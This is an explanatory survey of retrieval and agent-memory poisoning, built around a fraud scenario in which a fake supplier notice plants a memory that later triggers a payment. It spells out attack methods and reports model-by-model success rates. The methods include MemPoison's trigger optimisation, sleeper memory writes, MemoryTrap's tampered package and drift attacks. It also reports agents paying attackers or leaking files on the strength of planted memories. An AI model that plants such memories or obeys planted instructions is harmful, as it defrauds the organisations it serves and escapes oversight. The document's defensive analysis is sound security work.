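*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) tests servers hardened with descriptions that contain no policy, lists of permitted values, checks on sensitive parameters and detailed logs. A company can build its own servers this way, but it can't rely on a hostile vendor to do the same. For outside tools, the company can store a copy of the approved description and block the tool if the text changes, although this also delays harmless updates until someone reads them.

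### Who may read and who may write

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes access control as the first line of defence for a document store. Most of the evidence concerns who can read the documents. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) checked permissions at the moment of retrieval in a system shared by several customers, which stopped one customer's data from reaching another and added negligible delay. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, reports that the common practice of checking permissions only after fetching passages exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries.

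Write permissions can stop a false account number from reaching the payment agent. Read permissions don't help, because that agent is entitled to read the number. If the records agent may edit everything in the wiki except bank details, the fraudulent email no longer leads directly to a payment. However, an employee then has to enter every genuine change by hand, and the same email might fool the employee.

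### Labels that show where text came from

A provenance label lets the search or the agent give less weight to text from outside. The label has to be copied along with the text, or bank details from an email will appear in the wiki under the records agent's name. Older pages may have no reliable label, and someone has to decide how far to trust them.

A correct label does not show whether the content is true. Patil points out that an insider with a valid signing key can change a number and sign the new version, and a system that checks only signatures will accept it. Wrong labels are a problem too. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels are corrupted at random, whereas an attacker would choose which labels to corrupt.

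### Checking one source against another

The simplest form of cross-checking is to tell the model to be careful, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Dahal and Xiong told a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one poisoned passage, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on one set of questions. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a different model to look for contradictions, and attack success fell from 34% to 24%. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the model identified the contradiction but gave the false answer anyway.

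Yu and colleagues therefore took the decision away from the model that reads the documents. One agent turns each document into short factual claims. A second compares the claims, a third decides whether enough evidence remains, and a fourth writes the answer without seeing the original text. The comparison gives each claim a risk score:

R = I × (1 − S)

Here I is how much the claim changes the answer, and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects a claim if R exceeds 0.65. Suppose a planted account number has an I of 0.9 and an S of 0. Its R is 0.9, so the system rejects it. If the attacker plants more pages so that half of the related claims agree, R falls to 0.45 and the system no longer rejects the number. In the researchers' own tests, planted documents that backed one another up passed the comparison 70.3% of the time.

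Against a single planted document, the design reduced average attack success from 27.5% to 2.1%. It also declined to answer 40% of questions when nothing was poisoned. The undefended system answered every question but got 47% wrong, so the defence only lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 53% to about 49%. For supplier payments, sending an invoice to a clerk is usually better than making a wrong payment, but each refusal takes up clerks' time that the agents may have been bought to save. The formula would also reject a supplier's genuine new account, because it too has high influence and no support at first.

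Patil's system extracts each numerical figure from a document, looks up the same figure in other sources and flags disagreements. In a test on real tax publications, it caught all 430 alterations, while a detector based on embeddings missed 81.6%. But Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, which was true of 86 of the 199 distinct figures on record. When the attacker knew the method and disguised the numbers, for instance by spelling them out, detection fell to 69.1%. The method also works only if most of the sources have not been poisoned.

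Harrow's account number might appear only once in the wiki. The bank's record of past payments is a better second source because suppliers and the records agent can't edit it. If the number in the wiki differs from the account the company paid last month, the payment agent should stop.

### Reviewing edits

Someone then has to decide whether the change is genuine. Reviewing every edit would take more effort than the wiki is worth, so the company might review only changes to bank details, contact details and payment terms. The rule should depend on what changes rather than on who makes the change. *MemSentry* (2026), a detector for poisoned agent memory, shows the danger of relying on who made an edit. The detector never gave an edit by a fully trusted insider a high enough risk score to quarantine it, and it accepted more of the insider's edits as the insider's permissions grew.

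The reviewer also needs information from outside the store. The usual check is to call the supplier on a number the company had before the request arrived. If the attacker's notice also changed the contact details in the wiki, a reviewer who looks up the number there will call the attacker.

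## How does a false memory get stored, recalled and acted on?

Memory poisoning means causing an agent system to store false or hostile content in its persistent memory. Suppose the attacker posing as Harrow Paper words the notice of new bank details so that the mail agent also saves the note "Finance confirmed Harrow's new account by phone." Three weeks later, the payment agent notices that the account in the wiki differs from the one it paid last month. It should stop, but it retrieves the false note from the shared memory store, treats the new account as already confirmed, and pays.

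A memory is often a single sentence written by the system, with no trace of the letter that prompted it, whereas a wiki page usually has an edit history that may show who changed it.

### Write, retrieve, use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, study delayed attacks of this kind, which they call sleeper memory poisoning. They write the input to a session as U = (q, d), where q is the user's request and d is any document that comes with it. The session may then add to the stored memories M:

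M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

W is the process that decides what to write, and M′ is the store afterwards. In a later session with a new input U′, the system responds with

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

R picks memories out of the store, and the model G produces the answer or action y from the new request and those memories.

The attacker controls part of d and nothing else. To succeed, the attacker needs three things to happen:

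1. **Write.** W stores the attacker's false memory while the agent is handling the document.
2. **Retrieve.** R returns that memory in a later session, when the document is no longer in the context.
3. **Use.** G acts on the memory in the way the attacker wanted.

The chance of success is the product of the three rates, provided each one counts only the attacks that got through the stage before:

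P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve, once written) × P(use, once retrieved)

If writing, retrieval and use each succeeded 90% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 73% of the time. Retrieval and use correspond to the two conditions that Zou and colleagues set for a poisoned document in a search collection. Writing is an additional step, because the attacker can't add to the memory store directly and has to get the system to do it.

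### Who decides what to remember

In one common design, used by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model writes its own memories. The harness gives it a memory tool, which it calls when something seems worth keeping. An injected instruction to save a memory works like any other injected instruction, and it succeeds if the model makes the tool call.

In the other design, a separate memory manager, often a cheaper model, reads the conversation afterwards and extracts facts from it. Mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, works this way. The manager that Pulipaka and colleagues tested received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document. An attacker therefore has to get the assistant to repeat the false claim in its answer as if the user had said it, and the manager then has to record the claim. The researchers wrote a separate attack text for this.

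A manager usually makes it harder for an attacker to plant a memory, but how much harder depends on the model used. The researchers replayed the same conversations through five inexpensive managers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stored the attacker's memory in 63.8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 24.3%. The cautious managers often stored nothing in borderline cases, so a company that chose one might also lose memories it wanted. The study's main results come from Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five. Managers also run after the assistant has answered, too late to stop it from reading the hostile text.

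### From database access to a single document

Early attacks on agent memory required more access than most attackers have. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) adds records to an agent's memory and pairs them with a trigger. The trigger is a short string of words chosen so that a later request containing it will retrieve the planted record. The attacker needs write access to the database. At the example company, someone with that access could probably change Harrow's bank details directly and would have little need for a false memory.

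The MINJA attack (Dong and colleagues, 2025) requires only an ordinary user's access to an agent that keeps records of past conversations and reuses them for other people. The attacker asks questions with extra text that leads the agent through a chain of bad reasoning, then repeats them with less and less of that text. This leaves a record in memory that looks like a normal question followed by a flawed answer, and the agent may copy its reasoning when a victim asks something similar.

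The main criticism of both is that they idealise storage. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work assumed that memory keeps whatever the attacker says. Real memory systems discard remarks that seem unimportant, split a conversation into separate facts and reword what they keep. A planted chain of reasoning may lose a step, or end up in several entries that the system never retrieves together. MINJA also needs a new planted text for each question the attacker wants to influence.

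More recent attacks need only a document, web page or email that the agent reads during its normal work. The method is now also used outside research. Microsoft has found companies planting memories in assistants to promote themselves.

### How an attack survives selective memory

Wang and colleagues designed their attack, also called MemPoison, for memory systems that select and reword what they store. Like AgentPoison, it uses a trigger, but it prepares it in three ways.

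The attacker joins the trigger and the false content in one statement that makes little sense if split. For example, a note that an invented firm called Norvane Audit has cleared Harrow's new account is harder to break up than the word "Norvane" followed by an unrelated claim. The attacker also makes the trigger resemble a proper name, because models that summarise text tend to copy names exactly. The researchers scored candidate triggers with a separate model that recognises names.

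The last step concerns retrieval. The researchers adjusted the trigger one word piece at a time to lower two quantities:

- *Spread*, the average of ‖E(xᵢ) − μ‖²
- *Overlap*, the average of max(0, δ − ‖E(xᵢ) − cₙ‖)

E(xᵢ) is the embedding of a text that contains the trigger, μ is the average of all such embeddings, cₙ is the centre of a cluster of ordinary memories, and δ is a minimum distance. Low spread puts any request with the trigger close to the planted memory, so the search finds it. Low overlap keeps the memory away from ordinary requests, so the search doesn't return it until the trigger appears. If δ is 1, a text at a distance of 0.7 from a cluster adds 0.3 to the overlap, and a text at 1.2 adds nothing.

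The researchers tested personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 harmless memories. The attacker planted one false memory in a single turn of conversation. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three agents.

| Attack | Memory stores text word for word | Mem0 selects and rewords |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, adapted to work through conversation | 43–72% | 0–2% |
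| MINJA | 6–45% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison's trigger without the joining statement | 48–91% | 0% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 91–95% |

Selective storage clearly defeats attacks that don't account for it, but the comparison is arguably unfair to the older methods. AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the database, whereas here it had to work through a conversation. MINJA did badly with the medical agent (6%) even when the memory stored every word, so selection can't explain all of its poor results.

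MemPoison also works with recent models, with success rates of 85% for GPT-5.4 and 88% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the personal agent. Its weakness is that the trigger has to appear in a later request. The attacker could put the trigger in a second document for the agent to read, such as an invoice that mentions Norvane Audit, or include it in their own request if the agent serves many people. Neither step is needed for a false memory that comes up whenever somebody works on the same subject.

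### The sleeper study

Pulipaka and colleagues tested this simpler kind of memory, using the same attack text for every document. To develop it, they had one model propose texts and criticise the failures, tried the results on a smaller model, and used two Claude models to choose the best of 30 candidates. None of these models was among the six in the final test.

The test set contained 700 pairs, each made up of a document and an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, code and financial transcripts. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change what the assistant says, for example by making it favour a brand or treat a false claim about its user as true. In the other 200, the goal was to change what an agent does, such as making it send exported files to an outside address. A write counted as successful only if the stored memory kept the attacker's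 meaning.

| Model | Own tool, what it says | Own tool, what it does | Manager, what it says | Manager, what it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

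The attack text was fairly blunt. In a separate test of different wordings, GPT-5.4 saved the memory 97.5% of the time when the text openly asked it to and 2.5% of the time when the text only made a brief note. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing, it often warned the user about a suspicious instruction in the document. The GPT models usually ignored a failed attack without telling the user.

To test whether false memories were retrieved and used, the researchers took 400 of the goals and started new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory and half were not. In the agent tests, a separate model selected the memories, and the agents then worked in a simulation built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

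The agents recalled and acted on the false memory far more often when the request was related to it. In the agent tests, the selecting model returned the false memory for 94% to 98% of related requests and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the memory was in their context, the agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of sessions with related requests and 6% to 17% of sessions with unrelated ones. A memory system is supposed to retrieve whatever is relevant to the task, and a false note about Harrow's account is relevant to every Harrow invoice.

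The way the system selects memories also affects how often a false one is recalled and acted on. In a store of 40 to 60 memories, an embedding search that always returned the five closest entries retrieved the false instructions at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated tasks. Some products put every memory in the context. In the researchers' end-to-end estimates for unrelated tasks, GPT-5.5 carried out the attacker's action 2% of the time when a model selected the memories and 11% when all of them were present.

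### Multiplying the stages

For an agent with an external manager and a later task on a related subject, the three rates give

GPT-5.5: 46.5% × 96% × 79% ≈ 35%

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 5.5% × 94% × 60% ≈ 3%

With GPT-5.5, then, about one doctored document in three would eventually lead to the attacker's action, provided that a related task comes up.

This calculation assumes that the stored memories were as likely as the rest to be recalled and acted on. The researchers measured the stages separately, partly because Sonnet stored so few of the agent instructions that there would have been almost nothing to test in the later stages. Their breakdown by type of goal suggests that the stages are not independent. Instructions to leak data were among the hardest to get into memory, but once they were in the context, the agents acted on them more often than on most other kinds. Where that happens, multiplying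 averages overstates the attack's success.

The researchers also followed each attack through all three stages. On related tasks, attacks on the agent's actions succeeded end to end 65% of the time for GPT-5.5, 3% for Sonnet, and between 60% and 66% for the other three models they followed. Attempts to change what the assistant says succeeded 41% to 74% of the time. On unrelated tasks, no model's rate exceeded 5%. The 65% for GPT-5.5 starts from a writing rate of 79%, compared with 46.5% when it had an external manager, so it apparently describes an agent that writes its own memories. The two writing rates are therefore compatible, and the 46.5% is the relevant one for a company that uses a manager.

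Sonnet's 3% is almost entirely due to how rarely it writes false memories to storage. Once a false memory was in its context, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Its low write rate therefore gives little protection when a company's agents share a store and another model writes false memories to it more often. If the mail agent used GPT-5.5 and the payment agent used Sonnet, the same multiplication would give 46.5% × 94% × 60%, or about 26%.

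### The harness and the live products

Some of the differences between models in the table come from the harness, which is the software around each model. Each developer's harness has its own standing instructions, memory tool and way of presenting documents, and the researchers swapped harnesses between models in 100 cases. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 97% of cases with the GPT-style harness, 3% with the Claude-style one and 1% with the Gemini-style one. Sonnet stored it in 36% of cases with its own harness and 77% with the GPT-style one. Even with the GPT-style harness, Sonnet resisted instructions about agent actions better than the other two models, so its training seems to account for part of the difference.

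These harnesses were reconstructions, some based on leaked instructions, and the attack text used the same word for a user's profile as ChatGPT's memory tool. An attack text written for the Claude-style harness might have succeeded against GPT-5.5 more than 3% of the time. But the success rate fell from 97% to 3% with the same model, so a company can't judge its risk only by which model it uses.

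The researchers then tried 25 attacks on each of four live products, using attacks that had already succeeded against the same model in the laboratory. The attacks stored the false memory 24 times each in ChatGPT and Claude, 22 times in Kimi and 16 times in Gemini. The trials confirm that the laboratory versions resemble the real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would work. They also covered only the writing stage.

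### Effects that build up over many sessions

The sleeper study checked only one later session for each false memory. An agent in regular use runs for months and stores records of what it does, including anything it does because of a false memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The attacker added text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and did nothing more. In the banking tasks, for example, the attacker might try to make the agent send $10 to a particular account.

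The researchers compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6-Luna. They had another model improve the attack text for each system in a separate practice environment. The table shows the results of the improved attacks when all tasks in a sequence were of the same type.

| Memory system | What it supplies to the agent | Later tasks in which the planted content came back | Later tasks with the attacker's action | Sequences with at least one such action |
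|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on past sessions | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Letta | A permanent core plus search results | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Memora | Facts, with the original sessions behind them | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | Relations between people and things | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |

Graphiti stored some form of the attacker's text every time, so its better result comes from what it returned. It keeps the full record of a session but returns only relations extracted from it, such as who works for whom, and these often leave out the attacker's instruction. A-MEM returns notes that can contain much of the original session, including the attack. A company could reduce its exposure by choosing a different memory system, though it should first check that the new system still recalls the information its agents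 need.

In 19% of sequences with A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's action in the same session in which it first read the hostile document. In 71%, it did so at least once later. Someone who saw nothing wrong in that first session would therefore usually have missed an action that came later.

Yang and colleagues distinguish *persistence*, where the system retrieves the planted entry it wrote at the start, from *propagation*, where it retrieves a later entry that also carries the attacker's content. For example, if the payment agent pays the thief and the harness stores a summary saying that it paid Harrow at the new account, the agent will find both the false confirmation and a payment record that seems to support it the next time Harrow sends an invoice. Later copies were present in 40% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals before the attacks were improved and 63% afterwards. The researchers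 suggest that several agreeing memories make an instruction look like established practice, which is plausible, although they did not test it separately.

The effects were weaker when the store already held many memories. In a harder version of the test, the agents worked on mixed types of task after the system had stored about 48 ordinary conversations. The attacker's action then occurred in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Harmless memories compete for the same places in the search results, so an agent with a year of records is probably a harder target than a new one. Still, with Memora, where the rate was 5.3% per task, the action occurred at least once in 45% of the sequences, because the average sequence had about 21 tasks after the attack.

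The same attacks worked without adjustment on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but the results varied in ways that would be hard to predict. With Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash had the planted content in its context in every later task and acted on it in 15% of them, while GPT-5.6-Luna had it in context less often but acted on it far more often. None of the four is its developer's most capable model, so the rates may differ at a company that uses GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

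### MemoryTrap and spread between users

In 2026, Cisco's security researchers demonstrated an attack, which they called MemoryTrap, that altered the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. The attack began when a developer installed a software package that an attacker had tampered with. Many packages run a small script during installation, and this package's script rewrote the files in which Claude Code keeps its memories. Claude Code loaded those files into the model's standing instructions, where they had more authority than an ordinary document. The agent then gave the developer insecure advice in other projects and in new sessions, even after the computer had restarted. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code so that it no longer loads user memories into those instructions.

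MemoryTrap requires the attacker to run code on the developer's machine, which is far more access than Pulipaka and colleagues needed. An attacker who can do that can also steal passwords or files directly. The poisoned memory adds a foothold that looks like the agent's own notes and remains after the developer deletes the package.

Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, has argued that a single poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and sub-agents. It can spread between sessions if the harness simply reloads the memory. It can spread to another person if the two share something, such as a project folder that contains the memory files or an assistant with one store for a whole team. Wang and colleagues give Claude Tag as an example of such an assistant. In Slack, one agent serves everyone in a channel and builds up context from what they write, so a message from one member,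 or from somebody using a stolen account, can affect the answers that the others get.

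## Can poisoned memory be kept out, found or removed?

A company can try to block the false note about Harrow's new account before the mail agent saves it, find it in the agent's memory, keep it from influencing a payment, or clean up afterwards. Most published tests cover the point when an agent saves a memory, and several measure only whether the system stored it.

### Instructions to the model

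Pulipaka and colleagues tried four changes to the prompts of assistants that write their own memories. Plain hardening adds an instruction not to form memories in response to requests in outside content. Optimised hardening starts from the same idea, but a program called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the wording to counter evasive attacks. Marking encloses outside content in tags that label it untrusted and adds a strict reminder not to save anything from it. The fourth change combines plain hardening with marking.

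The researchers then adapted the attack by repeating their search for a good attack text, this time with access to the defended prompt format. The table shows the percentage of attempts to change what the assistant says that stored the false memory. The figure before the arrow is for the original attack text, and the figure after it is for the adapted text.

| Model | No defence | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Plain hardening and marking |
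|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 → 93.2 | 0.0 → 2.6 | 69.6 → 84.0 | 16.0 → 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 → 96.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

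Optimised hardening worked well against the original attack, with no model storing more than 6.2% of the false memories. Once the attack adapted, the rate rose to 64.6% for Kimi and 25.2% for DeepSeek (21.8% in the study's text). When the goal was to change an agent's actions, Kimi's rate rose from 2.5% to 37.5%. Sonnet and Gemini stayed at zero in both cases. Each figure in the table is based on 500 attacks, so a true rate of about 0.6% could still produce a result of zero.

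No wording worked best for every model. Marking protected Kimi even against the adapted attack, but GPT-5.4 still stored 84% of the memories, and optimised hardening worked far better for that model. A company that replaces the model behind an agent therefore has to test its defences again. The adapted figures may also understate the worst case, because several are lower than the original ones. The search sometimes failed to find an attack as good as the one it started with, and a more patient attacker might do better.

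The two kinds of hardening cost little in normal use, because the models still saved memories reliably when users asked them to.

### Scanners and what they miss

A separate model can read each document first and cut out any attack text it finds. The best scanner in the sleeper study, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating attack text. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it processes a document. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. A company can use a probe only on a model whose internals it can read, which rules out most hosted models.

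The attack texts in that study openly asked the model to save something. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) also tested attacks without such a request. Some state a plausible fact that the agent's own rules tell it to keep, such as a network policy. Others imitate the agent's record of a successful task. They measured how many attacks four injection detectors caught, and retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. PromptArmor here is a research method that uses a large model as a guard, not the vendor of the same name.

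| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms on harmless input | Caught when the wording was explicit | Caught when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
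| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

If the mail agent reads 1,000 documents a day and one of them is hostile, PromptArmor would raise about ten false alarms a day. It would catch the hostile document about two times in three, or less than half the time if the attacker had written it as a plain statement. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining hardly helped. That is fair for the share of attacks caught, but retraining did reduce CommandSans's false alarms, which had been too frequent for any company to accept.

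Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found that tone had an even larger effect. They planted false memories through emails and calendar invitations and asked a model to look for injections in these messages. It caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but 6% of those that described a false fact or made a polite request.

### Rules about what to save

Another approach is to save less. Dash and colleagues attacked two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34% of cases on average and Hermes in 67%. For plausible false facts, the rates were 8% and 65%. Hermes has a looser policy on what to remember, and it condenses its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters, which an attacker can reach by padding a document. Repeating a claim also helps the attacker, because the model tends to treat repetition as a sign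 of importance when it condenses the memory. The study ran both agents on the same single model, so the gap may be different with others.

Torres and colleagues turned the question of what to save into an explicit policy, called AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model rates each candidate memory from 0 to 1 for usefulness (u), reliability (r), type (t) and origin (o). Instructions have a type score of 1, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. Statements by the user have an origin score of 1, client emails 0.5 and unknown sources 0. The system then calculates

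U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

and saves the memory if U is above 0.4 and V, the vulnerability score, is below 0.6.

Harrow's supposed new bank details count as contact details in a client's email, so V is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the model rates them as essential and moderately reliable, U is 0.8 and the system saves them. V would be only 0.1 even if the sender were unknown. The formula scores instructions as dangerous and facts as nearly harmless, which may be why this level had so little effect in the tests. With GPT-5.4-mini, it still admitted at least 71% of the false memories.

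The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist. One item is whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour, and a bad score on that alone is enough for rejection. A second model then checks whether the attack text has manipulated the first. This level admitted 15% of the false memories on average with three models, but 77% with the fourth and smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, which couldn't follow the detailed format well.

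### Asking the user

The company could also have a clerk confirm each new memory. This helps only if the clerk knows whether the statement is true, and a clerk who wasn't on the call may not know whether "Finance confirmed Harrow's new account by phone" is true. Attackers can also exploit the confirmation. In one of the attacks that Dash and colleagues tested, the hostile document tells the agent to save something the next time the user gives an ordinary affirmative reply. This attack succeeded in 68% of cases with OpenClaw and 76% with Hermes. Confirmation is therefore more useful outside the conversation, in a window that shows the exact sentence and the document it came from. However, clerks who see dozens of these requests a day would probably stop reading them.

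### Memories that look harmless at first

All of these checks judge one memory at a time, before anything has happened. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that this approach is likely to miss. The researchers ran the benchmark's 1,227 cases on ten models. The benchmark is separate from the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues.

In the simplest cases, a single memory is openly false. In others, the attacker spreads the content over several memories that are each plausible. One might record that Harrow has two accounts, another that payments to the newer one arrive faster, and a third the newer account's number. In the remaining cases, the memory has no effect until a particular task comes up. For example, it might be an instruction to copy the month-end report to an outside address. The table gives the share of later responses that matched the attacker's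 goal, averaged across the models.

| Defence | All attacks | One false memory | Several memories | Waits for a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Lower weight for unreliable sources at recall | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| PromptGuard, an injection classifier | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
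| Consistency check before writing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Model as judge before writing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combined defence | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all attacks that used one false memory but let through more than a quarter of the triggered ones. The combined defence, which joins weighting at recall, checks before writing and a filter for anomalies, did best against every type. Without an attack, it reduced correct answers only from 94.4% to 93.8%. However, the 1,227 cases are a fixed set that nobody tailored to the defences, and Kimi's result with optimised hardening shows how much such figures can change.

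Tests that look at an agent's individual steps can also miss attacks that drift slowly or wait for a trigger, because their effects appear only in later interactions. Researchers including Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary found this by following 2,614 simulated attacks through many steps each, as one of them explains in an article republished by Stuff.

Drift gets past a check that compares each new value only with the previous one. Suppose the company lets the payment agent accept small differences between an invoice and the purchase order, and a check blocks any new memory that raises this tolerance by more than two percentage points. An attacker gets the agent to record a tolerance of 2% for Harrow, then 4%, then 6%. After ten such changes the agent accepts invoices 20% above the order, although no single change broke the rule. Comparing each new value with the one finance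 originally approved would catch this at the second step.

An agent with a delayed trigger behaves normally until the right task arrives, so a tester who examines it just after it reads the hostile document will see nothing wrong. Some of the simulated attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before they took effect. A security team that closes a case when an agent seems to be back to normal could close it too early. The article supports testing over many sessions, but it gives no rates for any of these patterns and doesn't show how often a single check would fail.

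### Controls on the store

The security company Forcepoint has proposed labelling each memory so that it can be inspected, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The label would give the memory's source, the type of source, whether a user confirmed it, and a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" would raise the score, as would a domain, contact or vendor new to the system. The false note about Harrow has neither feature, because it reports a phone call and Harrow is an existing supplier. The source label would help more if it named the letter that prompted the note.

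Labels become harder to keep accurate when a model condenses several memories into one. If a summary mixes a clerk's remark with a supplier's email, the safe choice is to give the summary the label of the less trusted source. After a few rounds of summarizing, much of the memory store would count as untrusted, including what the clerk said.

Keeping a separate memory store for each user or task limits how far a false memory can spread. A payment agent whose model rarely saves false memories would no longer receive those that the mail agent's model saved. But it would also no longer learn from the mail agent that Harrow likes to be paid on Fridays. Gao and colleagues found that content from tool results or other agents' messages corrupted behaviour more often than content in the user's own input, which is a reason to be strict about memories from those sources.

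Expiry is a less promising defence. Harrow's invoice arrived three weeks after the false notice, so deleting all memories after two weeks would have stopped the fraud. But it would delete everything true that the agents had learned about suppliers who invoice monthly. A designer might restart a memory's clock each time it is used, to keep useful facts, but then every invoice would also renew the false note. Gao and colleagues leave tests of expiry and access control to future work.

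A contradiction check works only if memory holds an older entry on the same subject, and it can't distinguish a fraudulent change from a legitimate one. It can only flag cases for a person to review.

### Screening at recall

Filtering memories by relevance gives almost no protection, because a false memory about Harrow is relevant to Harrow's invoices. Filtering by source works better against some attacks than others. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, giving less weight to unreliable sources reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several memories from 51.7% to 17.0%, probably because these attacks fail if one piece is missing. The same defense barely affected the other types of attack.

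AM-Sentry includes a screen that reviews each recalled memory before it enters the context. The screen discards memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions without a trusted source, make outside claims that nobody can verify, or contradict trusted information. With the screen added to the strictest writing policy, the average share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour was below 12% for three models and 20% for Llama.

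Torres and colleagues also measured how this protection affects the agents' performance. They gave the agents a simulated working week in which some deadlines and other details changed, then tested recall and tool use. For A-MEM, the system they discuss in most detail, the stricter settings lowered the overlap between the agent's answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy in choosing tools held up well. Llama's performance fell more because it also rejected legitimate memories. These are small losses for an office assistant. The protection is less certain, because the attackers in the study didn't know about the defence and the researchers chose the weights in their formulas by intuition.

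### No payment on the word of a memory

A stricter rule is that no memory may authorise a sensitive action. An attack on Eliza, an agent that can send funds, shows what can happen without this rule. Princeton's AI blog describes how a malicious user inserted a fake system message, which the agent stored as a standing instruction. When another user later made a normal request, the agent consulted its memory and sent the money to the attacker's wallet.

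The harness can enforce this rule by requiring evidence that can't come from memory. It can't check directly whether a memory influenced a tool call, because the call doesn't show which text led to it. At the example company, the payment tool would accept an account only if it matched the bank's record of past payments or an approval that a finance employee had entered in a system the agents can't edit. The false note might still lead the payment agent to attempt the payment, but the tool would block it.

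This protects only the actions on the list. The note could still influence what the agent tells the employee who has to approve the change.

### Finding the memory behind a bad payment

Suppose Harrow complains that it hasn't received its $4,800. To find the cause, the company needs to know which memories were in the payment agent's context, and a log of tool calls may not show this. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that when the harness adds memories by itself, such a log doesn't record the recall, so even the best software can't detect it by analysing the log. OpenClaw recalls memories through a search tool, which the log would show, but Hermes inserts them into the standing instructions at the start of a session. The harness therefore has to record the memories it supplies at each step.

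An investigator can then repeat the decision with one memory removed at a time. Gao and colleagues write the effect of removing memory i as Δᵢ, the difference between the response with it and without it. Two memories can also interact:

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

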